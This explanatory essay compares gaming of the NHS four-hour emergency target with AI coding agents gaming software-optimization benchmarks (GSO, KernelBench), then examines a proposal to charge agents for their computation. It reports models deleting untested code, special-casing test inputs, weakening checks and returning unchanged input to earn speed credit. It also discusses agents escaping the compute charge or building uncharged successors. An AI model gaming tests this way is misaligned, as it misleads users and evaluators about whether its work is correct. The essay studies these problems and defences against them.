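The number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval jumps just before four hours and drops just after, whereas it would change smoothly if nobody paid attention to the deadline. Economists call such a pile-up at a threshold "bunching". Between 2011 and 2013, more than 10 percent of patients left in the last ten minutes before the deadline, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute where two of the three researchers work.

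Mason and colleagues (2011) studied 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals over four years. According to *Emergency department crowding*, a systematic review, the share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 83.9 to 96.3 percent, and the median stay of admitted patients fell by 25 minutes. Admitted patients tend to stay close to four hours (223 minutes on average in 2011–13), so the lower median may partly reflect the same rush before the deadline.

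Bunching shows that the deadline had an effect, but staff could have produced it by finishing a patient's care sooner, sending the patient to a ward with the work half done, or entering a false time. Gruber and colleagues checked for false times by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait, since true waits should end in each digit about equally often. They estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1 percent of records. This test would miss a clerk who subtracted exactly ten minutes, which leaves the last digit unchanged, but other evidence also suggests that falsification was not widespread. In 2011–12, 23 percent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, and a hospital willing to alter its records freely would have closed such a small gap.

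Ambulance services seem to have been less honest about their target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts, with a spike at eight minutes. This spike looks like the one at four hours in emergency departments, but it came at least partly from rewriting times.

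### Waiting where the clock did not run

Bevan and Hood also report that the health inspectorate found hospitals that kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This improved the hospital's record without getting the patient treated any sooner, and the ambulance couldn't answer another call in the meantime. It is a clear case of cost shifting, partly onto people who had not yet reached the hospital. Bevan and Hood say only that such queues may have delayed help for seriously ill people, and their example of a death comes from a newspaper report.

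At one hospital trust, inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. These counted towards a separate target, which required patients to have a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when performance was measured. Extra staff help patients at the time, but they make the measured weeks a poor guide to the rest of the year.

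The worst documented harm came from a different waiting-time target, for new eye patients. A hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Its incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

In *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, Galloway, an emergency doctor, accuses hospitals of manipulating their figures for March and putting the sickest patients at risk. He may well be right, but these are still only allegations, and a newspaper article is weaker evidence than an inspection.

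Patient surveys also give reason to doubt the official figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients left within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may misremember, or count from a different moment. The survey figure was 69 percent two years earlier, so patients' accounts also suggest that waits got shorter. Nobody systematically audited the hospitals' data, and Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the reported improvement was real.

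### Estimating what would have happened without the target

The strongest evidence in the target's favour comes from Gruber and colleagues, who analysed records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The target applied to every hospital, and no systematic records of waits exist from before it, so the researchers had neither a control group nor a baseline. They used the bunching to estimate what would have happened without the deadline.

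They counted how many visits ended in each ten-minute interval, then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the intervals between 180 and 400 minutes, where the deadline might affect departures. They chose the lower limit by eye and moved the upper one until the extra departures before four hours equalled the missing departures afterward. They used the curve across the excluded range to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened the average stay by 7 minutes over all patients and by 21 minutes for those in the excluded range. Patients who would have left after the deadline without the target, but left before it with the target, left 59 minutes sooner on average.

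Deaths need another step. Patients who would have stayed longer tend to be sicker, so moving them to before the deadline raises the death rate there even if nobody's care changes. Let $\rho$ be the share of patients leaving in the fourth hour who would have left then anyway. Let $m_1$ be the death rate that these patients would have without the target, and $m_2$ the rate for those whom the target moved. The effect of the target is then

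$$\text{observed death rate}-\big[\rho\,m_1+(1-\rho)\,m_2\big].$$

As an invented example, if $\rho$ is 0.7, $m_1$ is 2.5 percent and $m_2$ is 4 percent, the expected rate is 2.95 percent. If 2.5 percent actually die, the target has lowered the rate by 0.45 percentage points. Gruber and colleagues did the same calculation for treatment and spending.

| Patients leaving in the fourth hour | Expected without the target | Change due to the target |
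|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a ward | 37.9% | +4.6 points |
| Sent home | 47.2% | −3.3 points |
| Referred elsewhere | 15.0% | −1.3 points |
| Tests per patient | 2.37 | +0.11 |
| Payments to hospitals over 30 days | $2,607 | +$129 |
| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points |
| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points |

Deaths within 30 days were 14 percent lower than expected. Deaths within a year were only 3 percent lower, mostly because many more patients had died by then for other reasons. The one-year estimate is also less than two standard errors from zero, so IFS's figure of about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, which refers to deaths within a year, is less certain than the 30-day result.

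If each death avoided adds only one year of life and there are no later costs, the target cost about $43,000 per year of life ($129 divided by 0.003). That is slightly above the British benchmark range of $28,000 to $42,000 that Gruber and colleagues cite.

They describe the extra admissions as placeholders, made to stop the four-hour clock. The evidence for this is mixed. They found no significant rise in days spent in hospital, but their margin of error includes a rise of almost three days per extra admission. The count of procedures is stronger evidence. Even the top of its margin of error is only about one procedure for every four extra admissions, compared with roughly seven for every ten ordinary ones. The government paid for these admissions, so it bore part of the cost of meeting the hospitals' time target.

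### What could undermine the estimate

The calculation estimates $m_2$ from patients who did overrun. If staff could not safely move the most unstable patients in time, the patients who overran would be sicker than the ones staff moved. The estimate of $m_2$ would then be too high, and some of the apparent lives saved would come from which patients staff moved.

Gruber and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to facts that a hospital can't change, where the effect should be zero. They found no significant effect for age or arrival by ambulance. The moved patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. A combined prediction of each patient's risk of death also showed no difference, but it explained only 6 percent of the variation in deaths, so doctors at the bedside could have seen a great deal that wasn't in the records. Still,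 doctors had little opportunity to choose which patients to move, because in a typical hour three or four patients were approaching the deadline and about as many doctors were on shift.

The causes of death provide another check. The target had its largest effects on patients with sepsis, stroke and other vascular conditions, where speed matters, and no significant effect on deaths from cancer. If the moved patients had been healthier in general, fewer of them should have died of cancer too. Staff could still have left behind the patients who were unstable that day.

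The method also assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours. When many patients were close to the deadline, new arrivals who could expect a stay of three to four hours waited longer, but those with shorter expected stays saw no similar increase. This pattern supports the assumption and shows that staff took time from some newcomers to get other patients out before the deadline.

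The estimate also covers only people who reached the department. It leaves out people who died at home because an ambulance was queueing outside a hospital, and harm from cancelled operations. The comparison keeps staffing and computer systems as they were in 2011–13, so it estimates the effect of removing the deadline from hospitals that had already organized themselves around it.

### Why the target could be gamed and still save lives

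Emergency departments mainly stabilize and diagnose seriously ill patients, and specialists on the wards provide most of their remaining care. Moving these patients out of the department sooner therefore usually means specialist treatment starts sooner. Of the time saved, 48 percent came from a shorter wait for treatment to begin and 45 percent from shorter treatment in the department. The record did not include deaths, but the time it recorded was one of their causes.

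The extra admissions don't seem to explain the benefit. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the more severe groups had larger reductions in waiting and in deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet the effect on deaths was about the same. The researchers caution in a VoxEU article that these comparisons are not causal.

The IFS suggests that the target worked because it covered everyone. Doctors can't always tell on arrival which patient with a headache is having a stroke, and a deadline for all patients also speeds up care for those whose urgency nobody has noticed. For a patient with a minor problem, the same deadline may only lead to an unnecessary night on a ward.

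So the effect of the target depends on how a hospital shortens the recorded time. Moving a patient with sepsis to a specialist ward shortens it and brings treatment forward. Holding the same patient in an ambulance also shortens it, because recording starts later, but this delays treatment.

### Changing the threshold

Hospitals have not met the 95 percent standard nationally since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. In 2019, NHS England proposed replacing the standard with several measures, including the average wait and the time to treatment for the most severe cases. An average counts every hour of a patient's wait equally, including those after the fourth. But a hospital could lower the average by hurrying patients with minor injuries while a few very ill people wait all night. The Institute for Fiscal Studies warned that a target only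 for severe cases would miss patients whose condition is hard to diagnose, and might tempt hospitals to manipulate the recorded diagnosis.

*The association between long emergency department stays and inpatient length of stay* (2026) reports that in 2023 a record low of 55 percent of patients in major departments left within four hours. The health service set an interim goal of 76 percent for March 2024. It has since adopted a measure of stays longer than 12 hours, with monthly national figures and penalties for poor performance. The new measure gives hospitals a reason to keep working on patients who have already stayed past four hours. It counts time from arrival, whereas the old trolley target counted only from emergency admission.

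## Coding agents asked to make software faster

GSO (Global Software Optimization) is a set of 102 tasks in which AI agents must make existing software run faster. The measured cost is running time, and an agent succeeds if the changed software still passes a set of correctness tests. An agent can reduce running time and still pass the tests by using a better algorithm or by leaving out work that no test checks.

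### The tasks and the speed threshold

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) builds its tasks from changes that expert developers made to speed up ten open-source projects. A language model picked out likely changes from the projects' histories and wrote tests for them. The researchers kept the changes that gave a significant speed-up on several tests, then reviewed them by hand. About two thirds of the tasks come from NumPy and pandas, two Python libraries for numerical computing and data analysis.

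The agent starts with the code as it was before the expert's change. It receives one performance test and has up to three hours to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. Its instructions are to keep the software functionally equivalent and not to overoptimize for that test's inputs. GSO then runs all of the task's tests on the patched code.

The speed-up on one test is the old running time divided by the new one. GSO combines the $n$ tests with a harmonic mean:

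$$S=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_{\text{new},i}/T_{\text{old},i}}.$$

Suppose a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean, which earlier benchmarks used, gives a speed-up of 10. The harmonic mean gives about 0.2, because each test now takes, on average, about five times as long as it did before.

To succeed, a patch must also reach at least 95 percent of the expert's speed-up. If the expert cut a test from 10 seconds to 2, the agent has to get it down to about 2.1. An agent that reaches 2.4 seconds fails, even though it has saved 95 percent of the time that the expert saved.

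GSO's main score therefore treats running time as a limit, and a patch that runs faster than the limit requires scores no higher than one that just meets it. Without the limit, an agent could succeed by changing nothing, since the original code passes every correctness test. Claude 4.0, the best model in the original experiments, passed the correctness tests on 70 percent of tasks, but it both passed them and met the running-time limit on less than 5 percent.

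### The 2025 audit

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain published an audit of how often agents had gamed the tasks. A patch counted as gaming if it produced a better measurement without the improvement the task asked for. GPT-5 judged each agent's patch, given the relevant tests, the expert's patch and a short rubric on what counts as improvement or gaming. Shetty and Jain collected several independent verdicts on each patch and took the majority. They also tuned the judge and the rubric by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand.

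| Patches that the judge labelled as gaming | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| All | about 30% |
| Those that passed the correctness tests | 18% |
| Those that also met the 95% speed threshold | 1–5% |

The correctness tests stopped only about two in five gaming attempts. Up to 30 percent of attempts by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, were gaming patches that passed the tests.

The speed threshold removed most of the rest because crude tricks rarely match an expert's work, but it also removed most honest patches. Models of that period mostly scored between 3 and 15 percent, so gaming on 1 to 5 percent of attempts could still account for a large share of their apparent successes. When Shetty and Jain deducted the gamed successes, o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. One task is worth about one percentage point,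 and several models were within a point of each other, so losing two or three tasks could move a model down several places.

Scores have risen a lot since then. According to GSO (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 percent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a table of results for 21 models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44 percent and GPT-5.5 at 40. GSO's public leaderboard now has a separate column for scores with detected gaming deducted, but the Stanford table doesn't specify which kind of score it lists, so some of the rise could be due to gaming.

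### What the tests did not check

Some patches removed functionality that no test checked. A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by deleting the code that registers certain new data types. Creating these types became almost instant, but programs could no longer save objects of these types in Python's standard format. The expert kept the registration and replaced one slow step in it.

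Other patches gained speed only on the inputs that the tests used. GPT-5 gave NumPy's exponential function a table of 65,536 precomputed answers, one for each possible value in a low-precision number format. Some of the tests used that format, but the function was no faster for numbers in any other format.

A patch can also weaken a check that the software makes on its own data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in Datasets, a library for handling machine-learning data. When a user requests rows by number and the numbers are consecutive, the library can copy the whole block at once, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one by one. The library must first check whether the numbers are consecutive. The expert's version compares every number in the list, while Claude's looked at only the first, middle and last.

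A list of five consecutive numbers starting at 0 must have 2 in the middle and 4 at the end. The list [0,1,2,7,4] has both, so the check accepts it and the library returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The user asked for row 7 and got row 3, with no error message.

The benchmark's tests used consecutive, reversed and random rows. Random rows almost never expose this fault. If a list of 1,000 rows comes at random from a table of 10,000, the chance that its middle and last entries both fit the pattern is less than one in 100 million. People's lists are often much closer to consecutive. If someone takes 1,000 consecutive rows and replaces a damaged one with a row from elsewhere, the three-position check misses the change in 997 of the 1,000 possible positions.

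This patch did save the time that was measured, but it was wrongly recorded as a success. The error was different when hospitals held patients in ambulances, because the measured time left out part of the wait.

Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark also does not measure memory use or how easy the code is to maintain. Some agents added code to an unrelated start-up file to replace a function, instead of improving the function where it was defined. Such a patch may run quickly but take later developers hours to understand.

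### Passing every test is a floor on a sample

A GSO patch must pass every test, so the success floor is 1 for the tested cases, but there is no floor for any others. Since the floor is already at its maximum, the designer can make the condition stricter only by testing more of what users do.

If $k$ tests were a random sample of users' requests, the chance that they would all miss a fault affecting a share $q$ of requests would be $(1-q)^k$. For example, 100 tests would miss a fault that affects 1 percent of requests about 37 percent of the time.

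This calculation is too optimistic for an agent that is looking for speed, because it assumes that faults fall at random, as a programmer's mistakes roughly might. Skipping work saves time, and the tests penalize it only when they check that work. An agent that tries many patches and keeps the fastest one that passes will therefore tend to end up with faults in the untested cases, even if it never tries to exploit the tests. This is the exchange argument of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell again, with untested behaviour as the omitted attribute. A test suite that has served human developers well for years may thus be too weak for an optimizing agent.

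A test can also check very little of the output it produces. Shetty and colleagues print one of their tests, in which NumPy replaces words in the lines of a book and in 1,000 random strings. The test compares only the shape of the result and its first five entries with the correct answer, so a patch that got every later entry wrong would pass.

The benchmark's developers knew about the general problem. During development, they found that models could pass some tests by storing the answers to repeated calls. They stopped showing agents that the calls would repeat, added tests with more varied inputs, and dropped some tasks.

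### Faster than what, and on which machine

KernelBench, another benchmark, has 250 problems in which a model writes GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven models with stricter rules. The standard tests feed each kernel random numbers between 0 and 1. One problem asks for a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. For inputs of the size used in the test, GPT-5.5's kernel returned its input unchanged. This gives the right answer for every number in the standard test but the wrong answer for every negative number, and the kernel was credited with a 374-fold speed-up.

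Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the same inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They also corrected the baseline. The kernels are compared with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The original benchmark left off a PyTorch setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster with a negligible loss of accuracy, although users can switch it on with one line.

With both the new baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than the code they were meant to replace. Most of this fall came from the new baseline rather than from catching gaming. The baseline alone affected 21.2 percent of problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6 percent, and both affected 2.4 percent. Gaming mattered more for single operations, where the hidden tests alone cut the average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17.

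The average covers only the problems that a model solves, which creates the same difficulty as counting steps only in successful runs. When Zhang and colleagues required ten times more numerical accuracy, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25. It rose because the stricter rule excluded many of the problems on which the model's kernels were slow, not because the kernels were faster.

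They also measured memory use, which the original benchmark leaves out. Twenty-eight percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. A kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash a system that worked before.

Running time also depends on the machine. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the experts' patches for three benchmarks on four types of cloud computer. The patches met the original validity rules in every rerun for 39 of GSO's 102 tasks, 11 of SWE-Perf's 140, and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498. Shetty and colleagues had found that comparing agents with experts on the same machine made GSO's scores robust to the choice of machine. That comparison helps, but it can't fix a task on which the expert's patch produces a speedup in some runs and not in others.

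In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) instead measure kernels against a theoretical minimum runtime, calculated from the number of operations, the amount of data and the chip's top speed. Changing a software setting doesn't change this target. If the calculation is right, a kernel that seems to beat the minimum must have skipped some work or done some of it untimed. When they ran an agent on their 235 problems, 14.5 percent of its submissions were still flagged for gaming.

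### Errors by the judge, and an unclear label

Shetty and Jain give no error rate for their judge. They checked patches it had flagged, which can reveal false positives but not missed gaming. Suppose the judge catches all gaming but also flags 5 percent of legitimate patches. A recorded rate of 30 percent would then mean a true rate of about 26 percent, so errors of this size wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

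The majority vote helps mainly with errors that are independent across verdicts. If each of five verdicts has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. But the five verdicts come from the same model with the same rubric, so the model may misjudge a piece of code all five times, and the audit would record that wrong verdict as high confidence.

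Zhang and colleagues used the same instructions to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judge 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. The judges flagged 48 kernels between them but agreed on only 6. The researchers read those 6 and counted 4 as real gaming. More than 4 kernels were probably faulty, because the 8 that only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the permitted error.

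One of the 4 is doubtful. The kernel computes a running product along each row and stops once the product is exactly zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. Claude objected that this would fail for numbers of 1 or more, but the kernel stops early only when the product is already zero, and multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. The shortcut fails only in unusual cases, such as an infinite value later in the row, and many engineers would accept it.

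*EvilGenie* (2025) reports a more favourable result for judges. In its coding tasks, a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. The two results are compatible, because a reader can easily spot an answer copied into the code, but an expert may need some time to assess a numerical shortcut.

Even an expert can't clearly classify some patches as specialization or gaming. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) calls the boundary "case-by-case", because a company that runs a program on one fixed workload may want code that suits only that workload. Zhang and colleagues allow kernels that rely on the input's size but not on its values. GSO's instructions call for general improvements, so a patch that helps only with the tested inputs violates the instructions, though it might be good engineering elsewhere.

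*SpecBench* (2026) counts an optimization as gaming if it makes the public tasks faster but not the private ones. This rule is easy to apply and requires no judgement about intent, but it puts an honest attempt that failed to generalize in the same category as a trick. It also does not flag a patch that makes the public tasks ten times faster and the private ones only 1 percent faster, so *SpecBench* also records the size of the gap between the two speedups.

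### What reduced gaming

Telling agents not to game the tests helps but does not solve the problem. GSO's instructions already warned against overoptimizing, and the audit still found gaming in about 30 percent of attempts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that explicit instructions reduced gaming substantially but did not end it. It also found that gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent in four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents at first reported speed-ups above 1,000× from kernels that returned stored answers, and the researchers then added rules against gaming to every agent's prompt.

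Another approach is to tell the agent less about the test. Zhang and colleagues had models rewrite the kernels that had gamed the test, this time without seeing the test inputs or their sizes, and none of the earlier tricks still worked. The result is encouraging, but it rests on four kernels. Hiding the sizes can also make kernels slower, because a kernel often has to be tuned to its input size to run fast.

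Broader tests address the problem more directly. For the row-number patch, adding a test with consecutive rows and a single replacement would probably have been enough. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel in a setting close to the full software that will use it, because a kernel that does well alone may behave differently there. Code review can find problems that the tests miss. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that GSO's judge caught common kinds of gaming that SWE-fficiency's automatic detector had missed. If people do the reviewing, the running time does not account for the time they spend.

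The results of hidden tests also have to be kept from the agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent that learns which hidden tests it failed could keep adjusting its code until it passes them, without fixing the fault. They gave each model a single turn per attempt, with no feedback.

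## A proposal to make an agent pay for its own thinking

The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because the designers left something out of the score. For example, a coding agent that tries many patches and keeps the fastest tends to end up with faults that no test covers. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment (2022) suggests penalizing the agent for the computation it uses to compare plans. Past some point, the penalty for searching further outweighs the benefit of a better plan, so the agent settles for one that is good enough.

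The proposal aims for what AI safety writers call mild optimization. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops. "Embedded" means that the agent's thinking is itself a process in the world, such as a program running on a chip, so the agent's objective can include a penalty for it. Kinniment offers the idea as a research direction, is very uncertain whether it is feasible, and doesn't expect a simple version to keep real agents mild.

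### When another computation is worth its cost

Kinniment worked out the proposal's main example before finding that an older theory covered it. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) treats a computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two 1968 papers, one by James Matheson on the economic value of analysis and one by the statistician I. J. Good on chess programs.

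The benefit of a computation is that it may lead to a better decision. Let $\mu_i$ be the agent's current estimate of how good option $i$ is, $\mu_i'$ its estimate after one more computation, and $c$ the cost of that computation. If the agent acts straight afterwards, the net value of the computation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big]-\max_i \mu_i-c.$$

Suppose a courier's usual route takes 7 minutes. Another route takes 5 minutes if a door is open and 11 if it is locked, and each is equally likely. Without checking the door, the courier takes the usual route, because the other averages 8 minutes. After checking, the courier takes the other route if the door is open and the usual one if it is locked, which averages 6 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if it takes less than a minute. If the other route took 8 minutes at best, checking would be useless however uncertain the courier was about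 the door, because the courier would take the usual route either way.

The formula treats the next computation as the last. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) define the full value of computation to include the benefit of useful computations that may follow, minus their cost. This is usually too hard to calculate, so programs use the one-step version instead. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald call the one-step assumption untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello used it to beat a standard search method soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

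Hay and colleagues later used a related rule in a program that plays Go on a small board. The program stopped simulating games once another simulation seemed worth less than a fixed threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the method it was based on. This shows that penalizing thinking can make an agent stronger for a given amount of computation, which is a different property from being mild.

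### Deriving the stopping rule

In Kinniment's example, the agent searches by drawing plans at random. Their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each draw costs $c$. The agent can stop at any time and use the best plan so far, whose value is $m$. The next plan is better than $m$ with probability $1-m$, and when it is better, it is better by $(1-m)/2$ on average. One more draw therefore gains

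$$(1-m)\times\frac{1-m}{2}=\frac{(1-m)^2}{2}.$$

The agent should stop when this is less than $c$, which is when

$$m>1-\sqrt{2c}.$$

Looking one step ahead is enough here because each further draw gains less as $m$ rises. If one more draw isn't worth its cost, a longer series isn't either.

Each draw beats the threshold with probability $\sqrt{2c}$, so an agent whose starting plan falls below the threshold needs $1/\sqrt{2c}$ draws on average. The last column below also assumes that one plan in a thousand is extreme in some way the designers would hate, and that these plans have the highest scores.

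| Charge per draw | Agent stops above | Average draws | Average value of the chosen plan | Average total charge | Chance of choosing an extreme plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 2% |

At a charge of 0.5 the threshold is zero, and the agent takes whatever plan it already has. With no charge it never has a reason to stop, so it almost certainly ends up with an extreme plan. The charge works in this example because the agent is equally likely to end with any plan above the threshold, and most of those plans are ordinary.

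The agent still maximizes its expected score, including the penalty for its thinking. Kinniment suggests that this could make the mildness more stable than a rule that makes the agent settle for less, since the agent has no reason to change how it chooses. However, it may still have a reason to reduce the penalty.

### A price, a budget or a floor

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) distinguishes three ways of limiting computation: a fixed budget, a price, and a requirement to use the least computation that still guarantees the result. The third sets the success floor at 1 and measures cost as computation. It describes A*, a route-finding algorithm that stops only when it can prove that no better route exists.

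Suppose that the value of a plan in Kinniment's example is its probability of success, and the designer wants an average of 0.95. An agent with a charge of 0.005 per draw reaches this average with a mean of 10 draws. An agent with a fixed budget needs 19 draws every time, because the best of $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$. The agent with the charge needs fewer draws on average because it stops early when it is lucky. But the charge limits only the average amount of thinking and, unlike a budget, sets no maximum. The agent searches longer when it is unlucky, and about one search in 200 takes more than 50 draws.

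Requiring average success of at least 0.95 leads to the same behaviour as the charge of 0.005. If every chosen plan must reach 0.95, the agent needs 20 draws.

The success floor and the price on thinking affect an agent differently as its task gets harder. If only one plan in 10,000 reaches the floor, a success-constrained agent makes 10,000 draws on average, whatever the charge for each, whereas an agent with only the price settles for a worse plan and may even give up. Kinniment describes an agent with a set of puzzles so hard, or a charge so high, that its best choice is to do no thinking at all. This could be useful if it leads an agent to switch itself off after finishing its work, but it is a failure if the agent hasn't started. Adding a success floor to the price keeps the agent from giving up on hard tasks, but it also removes the mildness on those tasks.

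### Whether a flawed charge protects itself

Kinniment expects that any real charge for thinking will have loopholes, and that some of the highest-scoring plans will exploit them. An agent could, for example, move its computation to a machine that nobody meters. The most original part of the proposal is its argument that even an imperfect charge makes the agent less likely to find the loopholes. At the first step the agent is still charged for its search, so it takes one of the first good plans it finds. If plenty of good plans don't evade the charge, it probably takes one of those.

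Kinniment also points out the weakness. After one full escape, the agent searches without limit at every later step, so the protection has to hold every time. Suppose that the extreme plans in the table are the escapes. With a charge of 0.005, the agent has a 1 percent chance of escaping at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one escape is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

Quadrupling the charge halves the chance of escape per step and lowers the total to 39 percent. Even an agent that searches as little as possible, by taking the first plan it draws, has a 0.1 percent chance of escaping per step, or 9.5 percent in total. Raising the charge can't push the risk per step below the share of escapes among the plans the agent considers. To keep the total under 1 percent, that share has to be about one in 10,000 or lower, and the designer would have to achieve this by some other means.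 Kinniment's remedies are a very low chance of escape per step, a limited number of steps, or an additional technique.

Partial escapes make the problem worse, because an agent that finds a way to halve the charge it incurs searches more at the next step and is then more likely to find a way to halve it again. Kinniment cautions that adjusting the strength of the charge could therefore change behaviour sharply and without much warning.

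All of this assumes that the agent finds escapes by accident. An agent that knows they exist may search for them. With a charge of 0.005, each step is worth 0.9 to the agent after costs. After an escape, each step is worth almost 1, so with 100 steps left the agent gains about 10 by escaping. Finding an escape takes 1,000 draws on average, at a total cost of 5, so the agent does better by searching until it succeeds, and its motive is to avoid the charge. With only ten steps left, it would gain about 1, which is less than the search would cost. The self-protection argument therefore seems sound for short tasks and for agents that don't know about escapes, but it is weak for a capable agent that runs for a long time, which is the kind that worries people most.

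### Thinking that someone else does

A commenter on the post asked why the agent would not build a copy of itself without the charge. The charge applies only to the agent's own thinking, so the agent has no reason to care whether its successor thinks efficiently. Kinniment accepted that a charge on computation is a crude measure with this gap, but replied that the mildness it induces might make the agent less likely to build such a copy. This reply repeats the self-protection argument and is only as strong as that argument. Building a successor is also an obvious idea that takes very few draws to find.

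The other response is to count the successor's computation as well as the agent's own. Kinniment doubts that anyone can specify well which computation to count. The total should include thinking that the agent hands to a helper or a successor, but not all the thinking that people do in future. If it included people's thinking, the agent could have a reason to prevent them from thinking. Stuart Armstrong has examined the problem of delegation to helpers and successors in detail.

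Another commenter proposed penalizing the agent for using negentropy, roughly the usable order that every physical process consumes, which would make the system "genuinely bounded". A successor could not escape the penalty if everything it consumed were counted. But the penalty would also apply to everything else the agent does, so it would no longer target thinking in particular.

### Deciding, doing and checking

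Even an ordinary meter on a computer chip cannot easily separate the computation an agent uses to deliberate from the computation it uses to act. Tuisov's theory covers only procedures whose internal steps do not affect the world until they produce a result, so it leaves out agents that deliberate while they act, such as a courier who looks down each corridor before choosing a turn. Kinniment expects that a real charge would apply to all the agent's computation, including what it uses to carry out a plan.

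The charge then affects which plans the agent prefers, as well as how long it looks for them. Suppose one plan is worth 0.90 and the charge for the computation needed to carry it out is 0.15, while another is worth 0.80 with a charge of 0.02. The agent picks the second because it is worth 0.78 after the charge, compared with 0.75 for the first. If the designer raises the charge to make the agent search less, the agent's preference for simple plans also gets stronger. Kinniment suggests building systems in which carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan.

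Simple plans may be easier for people to follow, but consideration for others often takes computation, so a preference for simple plans can discourage it. For example, an agent that has to free up space on a shared disk can delete every file older than a year, which is much simpler than working out which of those files people still need.

A charge on thinking also applies to checks for side effects. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations an ideal agent makes is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$, the charge per computation. If knowing everything about a plan's effects would improve the agent's score by 0.05 on average, and the charge is 0.02 per check, the agent makes at most 2.5 checks on average. This limit is reasonable if the score includes the harm. If the score leaves the harm out, checking for it is worth nothing to the agent, so any charge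 makes it skip the check. Mild optimization is meant for cases where designers have left something out, so this objection applies where the proposal is most needed.

The one-step rule can skip worthwhile checks even when the score is right. Suppose an agent needs two checks before it has enough evidence to change its plan. Each costs 0.01, and together they would improve the result by 0.05. Neither check alone would change the plan, so a one-step agent makes neither and misses a net gain of 0.03. Hay and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 25 options, where the one-step agent soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

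One reply is that an agent that searches less also proposes fewer strange plans, and ordinary plans need less checking. This is reasonable when people have used similar plans for years and know what they lead to. Another reply is to leave checking out of the agent's cost. The designer then has to distinguish checking from searching, and an agent could keep its comparison of plans from being counted by calling it a check.

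### Neural networks that learned when to stop

Researchers had put a price on computation inside neural networks well before Kinniment's post. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network process each input as many times as it needed. After each pass, an extra unit produced a number between 0 and 1, and the network stopped when these numbers added up to almost 1. Without a limit, networks trained this way tend to go on for as long as they can, so Graves added a charge to the quantity that training minimizes:

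$$\text{total loss}=\text{prediction error}+\tau\times\text{computation}.$$

Here $\tau$ has the same role as $c$. Ideally, Graves would have limited each network to the fewest steps that solve the problem, but finding that number in general would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A designer who asks for the least computation subject to a success floor has the same problem and must accept an approximation.

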